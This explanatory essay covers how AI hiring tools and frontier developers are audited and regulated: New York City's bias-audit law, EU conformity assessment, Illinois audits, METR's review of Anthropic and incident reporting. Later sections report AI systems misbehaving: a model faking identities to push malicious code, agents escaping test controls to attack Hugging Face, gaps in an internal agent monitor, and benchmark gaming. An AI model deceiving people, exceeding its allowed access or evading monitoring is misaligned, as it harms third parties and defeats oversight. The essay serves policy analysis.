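Rerunning a model with changed inputs can show what decided one applicant's case, but finding out whether a tool rejects women or Black applicants more often than others requires counting the results for everyone who applied. New York City has required employers to publish such counts since it began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023. The law is the best-documented test so far of compulsory public audits, because researchers have collected the audits and state officials have examined the city's enforcement.

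### What employers must do

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have a bias audit from within the past year, publish information about the audit, and notify candidates or employees.

The employer hires an independent auditor, who cannot have a financial stake in the company or in the outcome. The auditor compares the tool's results for men and women, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. The audit doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy. The employer then posts a summary on the jobs section of its website, including the number of applicants whose sex or race it doesn't know.

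The notice tells candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. As Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance*, the employer doesn't have to offer another selection process unless a different law requires one, for example for a disabled applicant. Anyone else who objects to the tool may have to apply elsewhere. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates candidates' rights when it describes a right to "opt out" by asking for another process.

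Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so the cost of ignoring it is unclear. A single violation that lasted a year would cost at most $547,500.

These penalties apply to missing audits and notices. No audit result bars an employer from using its tool. An employer whose software selects Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants complies with Local Law 144 if it publishes that figure and sends the required notices. Discrimination law still applies, but other agencies enforce it, mainly the city's Commission on Human Rights and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC).

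### The impact ratio

For a tool that decides who advances, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool selects. The impact ratio compares that with the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

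US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group. The women's ratio in the example narrowly meets this standard, known as the four-fifths rule. The EEOC calls it "merely a rule of thumb", and whether a ratio falls above or below 0.8 doesn't by itself establish whether a method discriminates unlawfully.

Now suppose the tool also rejected 20 applicants who had left the question about sex blank. The auditor reports their number but leaves them out of both rates, so the published ratio is still 0.8, although the true ratio depends on how many of the 20 were men and how many were women.

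| The 20 rejected applicants | Women's selection rate | Men's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the audit | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.80 |
| All women | 40 of 120 | 50 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Ten women and ten men | 40 of 110 | 50 of 110 | 0.80 |
| All men | 40 of 100 | 50 of 120 | 0.96 |

The tool would therefore fail the four-fifths test if more than half of the 20 were women, and nobody reading the audit could tell.

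Many tools give applicants a score and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample and divides those shares in the same way. But few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, the selection rate is 4% for women and 16% for men, which gives a ratio of 0.25.

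The median is also a poor cutoff when scores are coarse. If a tool rates people in half-points, many applicants will score exactly at the median, and the auditor can't count any of them as above it.

### Why so few audits appeared

Wright and colleagues ran the first large search for audits and notices about five months after enforcement began. They had 155 students act as job seekers and check the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice.

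In a longer search for *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening, though not all of it would fall under the law.

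It is tempting to conclude that most employers break the law, but neither search can establish that, because each employer judges for itself whether the law covers its tool. Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why a search might find nothing. Some are lawful:

- The employer doesn't use such a tool.
- It has decided, perhaps correctly, that its tool is outside the law.
- It sends candidates the notice by email or post.

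Others point to a breach:

- It doesn't know about the law.
- It uses the tool while still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but keeps it private to limit its legal risk.
- It has posted the documents where job seekers are unlikely to find them.

An outsider can't tell these cases apart without knowing what tool the employer uses and how much weight recruiters give it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

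The law's narrow scope comes largely from DCWP's rules on how much a tool must influence a decision. Before the rules were final, the civil-liberties group NYCLU (2023) warned that they would limit the law's "scope and effect". The statute itself also leaves gaps, because it places duties on employers and employment agencies but not on the software companies that train the models, many of which are outside the city's jurisdiction. Auditors may struggle to get the data because the employers who hire them don't hold it.

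Employers with poor audit results also have a financial reason not to publish them. A published impact ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination suit that costs far more than the city's fine. The 13 distinct audit reports in the Wright study contained 386 impact ratios, and 96% of them were above 0.8. That could mean that hiring tools in New York are mostly fair, or that employers with unfair ones keep their results private.

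### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports, some from employers and others from vendors, containing 116 audits. Each audit covered one tool and one type of job if the report separated them. Six researchers copied the results into a single dataset, by hand where the software failed, and checked every entry against the original.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
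| Reports based on records of the tool's real use | 75% |
| Reports based on test data | 16% |
| Reports that don't make the type of data clear | 9% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| Audits that lack some applicants' race or sex | 83% |
| Audits with no identifiable date of first use, which the law requires | 86% |
| Audits with no identifiable job or position | 62% |

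The 53% and the earlier study's 96% can both be correct because an audit contains many ratios, one for each sex, each racial group and each combination. If every ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of containing at least one that did. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate. The remaining cases had no clear pattern.

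Some of these low ratios are probably due to chance because the groups are small. If the most successful group has a selection rate of 50% and the tool selects three of ten applicants from a small group, the ratio is 0.6. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.8, so readers need to check the group sizes as well as the ratios. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids such erratic ratios, but the audit then often has none for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

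Auditors calculated impact ratios differently because they interpreted the rules differently, particularly on which groups could serve as the comparison. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1.

**Missing data.** Several audits lacked race or sex for far more applicants than they had it for. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rate each group could have had. If the tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x applicants are unknown, then

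s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x).

The lower limit is the group's rate if every unknown applicant belonged to it and failed, and the upper limit is its rate if they all belonged to it and passed. For the women above, s is 40, n is 100 and x is 20, so their rate lies between 33% and 50%. If the men's rate stays the same, the ratio is between 0.67 and 1.

Across the audits that reported how many applicants' demographic group was unknown, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is an extreme case, since the unknown applicants won't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. These figures show that a published ratio of 0.85 can establish little when half the applicants are missing from it, but they don't estimate how many tools discriminate.

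Auditors could narrow the range with little extra work by publishing a selection rate for people of unknown sex or race. The employer in the example knows that it rejected all 20 applicants who left the question blank, but the law doesn't require the auditor to publish that rate. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require it.

An auditor may use test data, which is invented or borrowed, if there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. At least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores are about equal for every group, so the ratios comparing groups will be close to 1 however biased the tool is. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

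The rules let an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer may rely on an audit that contains few or none of its own applicants. For example, one employer's settings might lead the tool to select 50 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.4. If other customers together select 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, the pooled rates are 50% and 47%, and the employer can publish a ratio of 0.94.

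Readers usually can't tell when this has happened. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that contained many identical figures and probably drew on the same analyses. That may be lawful, but a job seeker reading JetBlue's audit would reasonably assume it was about JetBlue.

Some companies claimed more for these audits than the figures could support. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything.

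Comparing audits from one year to the next is also difficult, because employers often posted the new audit at the same web address, erasing the old one. For 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could find only 13 successors from 2024, though the law requires a new audit every year while the employer uses the tool. They conclude that the audits do not adequately evaluate bias, even where the auditors followed the rules. That seems right, and most of the reasons lie in how DCWP's rules define the audit.

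### What state auditors found at the agency

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DCWP received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in that period, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026).

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints process by calling 311, the city's general hotline, with invented cases. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Because most of the test calls never reached DCWP, two complaints in two years are very weak evidence of how many employers comply. Many applicants also wouldn't have known there was anything to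 report, because an employer that ignores the law doesn't tell them about the tool.

DCWP had looked for breaches itself only once, when it reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated these, and one company may account for several of them. Still, differences of judgement alone can't easily explain the gap. The agency didn't use its "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews or consult the city's technology office.

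The choice of companies was also a problem, because DCWP took them from lists of published audits that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. It therefore checked only employers that had at least tried to comply and left out any that had published no audit.

In June 2025, the agency's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the agency "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination ..." and had received no new resources for the law. She described an "education-first approach" and noted that there had been few complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

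Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the agency no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the agency may act on its own initiative and rarely does. If the Comptroller is right, the agency chose to wait for complaints, though a lack of staff partly explains that choice.

### Who could correct what

Several of these failures would persist under the most energetic enforcement, and the City Council would have to act on only some of them.

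| Failure | Where it comes from | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Employers can decide that their tool is outside the law | The definition in the agency's rules | DCWP, by changing the rules |
| Software companies have no duties | The statute | City Council, as far as its jurisdiction reaches |
| A bad result has no consequence | The statute | City Council |
| The median hides what happens at the real cut-off | The metric in the agency's rules | DCWP, by changing the rules |
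| Missing, invented or pooled data can hide a disparity | The agency's rules on what auditors may use and must report | DCWP, by changing the rules |
| Complaints go astray and reviewers miss breaches | The agency's practice | DCWP, without any change in the law |

After the Comptroller's report, DCWP promised to work on the last of these. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It agreed to track complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office, check whether employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. Timko and Schmidt's employer, DCI Consulting, sells hiring audits and produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied.

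The agency declined to research why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential breaches the Comptroller had identified. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. The first argument is circular, because the agency can't find widespread non-compliance if it looks only where someone has complained.

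The agency has since become much more aggressive overall. Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. He testified in May 2026 that the agency had an authorised staff of 561, the highest in its history, but had filled only 409 of those posts (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). He listed settlements and lawsuits against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, employment agencies and a used-car dealer, none of which concerned Local Law 144.

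The agency may turn to hiring tools next. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. It also describes a new research and analytics division, which could give the agency some of the expertise that Mayuga said it lacked. A bill before the City Council would create an office inside DCWP, with its own online portal, to handle complaints about unlawful uses of AI.

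But Levine may not regard a disclosure law as the best use of his new staff. In an April speech on personalised pricing, *Remarks as Prepared* (2026), he rejected the idea that "more disclosure or so-called transparency tools" are the answer to large imbalances of power. He prefers simple limits on what companies may do, such as the city's minimum pay rate for delivery workers. Local Law 144 sets no such limit. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but the employer with the ratio of 0.25 at its real cut-off could still publish a ratio of 1 and keep using the tool.

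## Who checks developers, and what access they need

In New York, employers hire the auditors of their own hiring tools, and the auditors can count only the records they receive. Any arrangement for checking AI developers must also settle who picks and pays the checker and what the checker may examine. Four such arrangements are in use or forthcoming.

| Arrangement | Example | Who pays | What the checker examines | Who sees the result |
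|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Credit scores under the EU AI Act | The developer | Its own technical file and quality management | Authorities, on request |
| Approved outside body | Some biometric systems under the EU AI Act | The developer, through a fee | The file, the data and, if necessary, the model | The developer and authorities; the public learns that a certificate exists |
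| Auditor hired by the developer | Large frontier developers in Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | Whether the developer followed its own framework | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions |
| Government tester | The UK's AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | What the model can do and how it behaves | The government and the developer; the public gets what they publish |

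*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines a "third-party auditor" as someone the audited organisation did not hire, such as a regulator, a journalist or a non-profit. The Illinois act calls its auditor an "independent third party", but the developer hires that auditor, so under the paper's definition it is an external auditor.

### Which systems a developer may certify itself

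Article 43 of the AI Act determines who carries out the conformity assessment of a high-risk system. For seven of the eight headings in Annex III, including employment, credit and law enforcement, the developer does it alone, and no outsider has to review the system before it is used. The developer verifies that its quality management meets Article 17, checks the technical file against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match the file. Then it signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.

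The rules for biometrics are stricter. A company that sells software for identifying faces in a crowd may certify itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise, a notified body, which is an outside organisation approved by a member state, must do the assessment. If the customer is a police force or an immigration authority, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

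Because only the standard on quality management is in place so far, a face-recognition company that had to comply today would need an outside check. The credit-scoring company would still certify itself, although it would have hardly any standards to measure its model against.

For AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, the outside body that carries out the check product law already requires also checks whether the AI requirements are met.

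The developer of a biometric system must give the notified body full access to the training and test data, through a remote connection if appropriate. If the body isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, it runs its own. It can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after all other reasonable ways of establishing compliance have failed. A body that designed the system or advised on it cannot assess it. A certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years.

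These checks depend on having enough notified bodies. Each member state must set up an authority to approve them, and the EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because national authorities weren't ready. If few approved bodies can handle face recognition by December 2027, developers will have to wait to be assessed.

### Illinois's audit of frontier developers

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois act as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. Large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as such, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*. A federal regime can replace the Illinois rules only if its audits are at least as rigorous. *Show Your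 Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations under heavy industry influence.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the terms:

- **Independence.** The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result.
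- **Contents.** The report must cover whether the developer substantially complied or materially deviated, its internal controls and governance, the audit's methods, and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.
- **Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.
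- **Retention.** The developer keeps the full text for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years.

State officials therefore start with the same redacted text as everyone else.

The act also regulates the auditor's access, according to the bill summary in BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*. The access an auditor needs depends on what the developer has promised. Suppose a framework requires staff outside the product team to run 40 hacking tasks on every new model, and requires the chief executive to approve in writing the release of any model that solves more than 15. To check this, the auditor needs the release dates, test logs, testers' reporting lines and signed approvals, but not the model itself. The developer has complied even if the tasks were too easy or the testers gave up too early. The audit tests whether the developer followed the process it was bound to follow, so a clean report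 doesn't mean the model is safe.

There is a good case for starting with facts an auditor can verify, such as a missing signature, because an auditor who had to certify safety would be offering an opinion. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. She argues that companies don't make structured claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned in training to game the benchmark.

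Trade groups including NetChoice argued against any audit, calling the requirement premature because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or accepted safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights answers that 2028 leaves time to prepare and that the requirement will create demand for auditors and methods. That seems right for an audit this modest, since checking whether a company kept its own written promises is ordinary auditing work. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill.

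Vague promises are the bigger problem. The Center quotes an existing framework that says "we may also solicit external expert input". No evidence could show that a developer had broken that promise. Illinois is the only state that requires an audit, but it copied California's softer wording on frameworks, so it doesn't require frameworks to be easy to audit. New York's requirement for detail may help, because a developer covered by both the New York and Illinois laws will probably write one document for both.

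### What each level of access can test

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the system, which they call black-box access. The auditor chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, but doesn't see the code or the training data. An output is conclusive evidence of what the system does, while a description of how the developer built it is less so. The same test still works after the developer retrains the model, and it doesn't expose the developer's algorithms.

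One approach treats an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from an assumption and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Like a legal presumption, this assumption determines who has the burden of proof.

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives a harmful answer to at most 1% of requests for help making a virus more dangerous. An auditor sends 500 such requests and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the starting assumption.

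- If the auditor presumes that the claim is true, it can reject the claim only after ten or more harmful answers.
- If the auditor presumes that the claim is false, the developer proves its case only with no more than one harmful answer.

If an audit finds two to nine harmful answers, the side with the burden of proof loses. Presuming compliance favors the developer. Under that presumption, a model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time, twice the promised rate, would pass about 46% of such audits. A larger sample would narrow the range in which the presumption decides the outcome, but a law or contract would still have to choose a presumption.

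Cen and Alur acknowledge that queries also can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. They suggest adding access where a claim requires it, for example to the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer. They think access to the entire training process is often unnecessary.

| Access | A claim it can test | A claim it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The model refuses nearly all dangerous requests | The model would behave the same if it didn't suspect a test |
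| Internal model data, such as written reasoning and scores of unreleased models | Capabilities are growing no faster than before | Managers saw the results before they approved the release |
| Documents and staff | The developer ran the promised tests on time | The tests would have caught a dangerous model |

Evaluators now often combine their own testing with information from the developer. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) could query the model for ten business days with its reasoning visible, and ran a small number of tests. But its assessment of the model's ability to do AI research relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. An evaluator relying on such information can spot implausible claims but would have trouble detecting a false score.

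Reviewers can sometimes test a developer's argument from documents alone. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research. It criticised the small sample in a staff survey the report relied on, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

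Outsiders need access inside a company to check its safeguards. The research groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on an exercise inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

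Government testers face the same limits if developers let them in voluntarily, though they don't depend on the developers for money. They can also uncover behaviour that the developer then has to explain. Bot Mutiny reports that in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to press a real volunteer on the coding platform GitHub to approve malicious code. The institute's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm, but testers of powerful models evidently need their own safeguards.

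### METR's review of Anthropic

In the most extensive outside review so far, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A developer whose models help build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities sooner than it or a regulator had planned for. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October 2026.

Anthropic showed the reviewers data on each stage of training and the computing power it used, benchmark scores of unreleased models, analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) The reviewers also held about 15 interviews. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems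 or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

The public part of the estimate uses an index that combines many benchmark scores:

acceleration = growth in the index per month since October 2025 / growth per month before

Bot Mutiny gives METR's result as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

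Access to unreleased models made a difference here, because their scores make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at the public models can still argue this.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic wrote there that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative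 than "less than two".

The published sentence was accurate on Anthropic's central estimate, but it concealed how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed low catastrophic risks, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this, because doing so required comparing it with the other version.

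### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

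METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe which findings depended on them. These rights are valuable. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms, which gave the reviewers only the internal report and let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing and the conclusions stayed the same. But if developers can veto reviews, the public can't tell how many unfavourable ones were withheld, much as it can't tell how many New York employers withheld a bad audit.

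Some secrecy is reasonable. An estimate of which training methods work best would help competitors, and if AI is already speeding up research, helping them all go faster has its own risks. But withholding the estimate also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders who can't see the redacted text can't tell how much was removed for each reason. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. That would let elected officials examine the evidence without giving it to competitors.

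Wider access also creates more places where someone could steal the information. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but called both incidents near-misses. It limits the most sensitive information to the researchers directly involved, who refer to unreleased models by codename, according to its account of its confidentiality rules (METR 2026).

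Another option is for evaluators to work at the developer's offices. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This should reduce the amount of material that leaves the building, but Anthropic can still require some redactions.

### Who chooses and pays the checker

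An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but the developer still decides whether to hire the same firm next year. The pressure is greater because few companies count as large frontier developers. A firm that audits five of them and writes one harsh report could lose a fifth of that business.

METR avoids much of this because it is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the review, apart from free use of the models. But one member of the team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, and received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions.

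Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. This requirement is sensible, but Anthropic wrote it and picks the evaluators who meet it.

Other industries do more to oversee auditors. Cen and Alur point to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States and the Financial Reporting Council in the UK, which oversee the auditors of company accounts. They also cite the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the largest online platforms can't keep the same auditor for more than ten consecutive years. An oversight board could compare how strictly different firms judge similar frameworks, and would have noticed a New York auditor that never seemed to fail anyone. A ten-year limit on its own is too long for AI, where a developer may replace its models several times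 a year.

The most direct remedy would be for the state to choose the auditor and bill the developer. Illinois already has part of this arrangement, since large developers must pay their share of the agency's administrative costs, according to Morrison Foerster. Developers should be able to afford the audits, because METR's review took about 28 person-weeks, which is very little for companies of this size. It may be harder to find enough qualified people who don't want a job at one of the companies. Governments partly draw on the same pool. METR, for example, gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office.

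Changing who pays the auditor wouldn't by itself give the auditor more access. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the review, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR had no legal right to insist on it, whereas a notified body in the EU can refuse the certificate if a developer withholds the training data.

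## How regulators find and punish breaches

METR had no legal right to see what Anthropic withheld. Regulators often have such a right, but they have difficulty working out which of thousands of companies to ask. They can learn of a breach from companies' own filings and incident reports, from complaints and whistleblowers, or by inspecting a company they have chosen themselves.

### Filings and inspections

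The first filing under California's privacy regulations is due on 1 April 2028. An employer that began ranking applicants with software in January 2026 will have used it for 27 months by then without reporting anything, and its filing will contain little more than how many assessments it did and of what kind. The privacy agency could spot a lender that advertises instant automated loans but reports no assessments. It can't tell from the filing whether an assessment is any good, and it will miss a company it doesn't know about. The attorney general may demand an assessment at any time, as National Law Review's *California’s ADMT Regulations* (2026) points out, which gives companies some reason to make their assessments thorough.

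Inspections can uncover more. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand a developer's documents and, if those aren't enough, test the model itself. An inspector who compares the test logs with a Model Report could find a failed test that the developer left out of the report. But inspections cover only the companies selected for them, and New York City's agency selected only employers that had already published audits. Inspectors also can't examine records that a company never kept.

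### Incident reports

Developers of the largest models must report certain accidents on their own initiative. METR lists the deadlines:

| Where | What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| All three states | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
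| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident, counted from the day it discovers the incident. If an AI agent disables its monitoring on 1 March and staff first read the logs on 12 April, the report is due on 27 April. A company that rarely reads its logs can therefore report much later than a careful one without breaking the law.

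The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. The California Legislature listed four kinds in SB 53:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

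In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents had got past controls meant to keep a cybersecurity test off the internet, and they accessed five customer datasets. No one has reported a death, an injury or anything like $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth definition could apply. Even that is doubtful, because OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents broke through the controls without deceiving anyone. SB 53 may therefore not have required OpenAI to report the incident, even though it is the best-known loss of control so far. Under the EU Code, it looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days, provided the Code's duties extend to such tests.

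Amendments narrowed California's SB 53 by limiting some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The July 2026 version of the federal FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, counts any loss of control over a frontier model and any theft of its weights as an incident, whether or not someone is hurt (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*). This seems the better rule, because a regulator can learn as much from a near miss as from a disaster, with far less harm.

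California also exempts the reports from its public records law, and from 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information about them once a year. Secrecy may make companies more candid, but the law covers so few developers that a summary vague enough to protect them can't tell the public much. A developer that learns more "may" amend its report but doesn't have to. The EU Code requires developers to send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, then a final report analysing the root cause within 60 days.

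### Complaints and whistleblowers

Complaints work best when the victim can see the breach. If a rejected applicant in California asks how software assessed her, the business has 45 days to answer and can extend that by another 45. She can complain if no answer comes, but she can't tell whether the business ever made a risk assessment. In New York City, where applicants might not know that a tool had scored them, the agency received two complaints in two years.

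An employee may have seen a manager ignore a failed test, or been told to leave it out of a report. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage risk when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, if they reasonably believe that their employer's actions pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, and whistleblowers are entitled to monthly updates on the investigation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of a statute, including SB 53, from retaliation.

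The largest gap is that SB 53's whistleblower protection excludes contractors, whom the legislature removed before passing the bill. Developers often use outside testers, so some of the people most likely to notice a danger could lose their work for reporting it.

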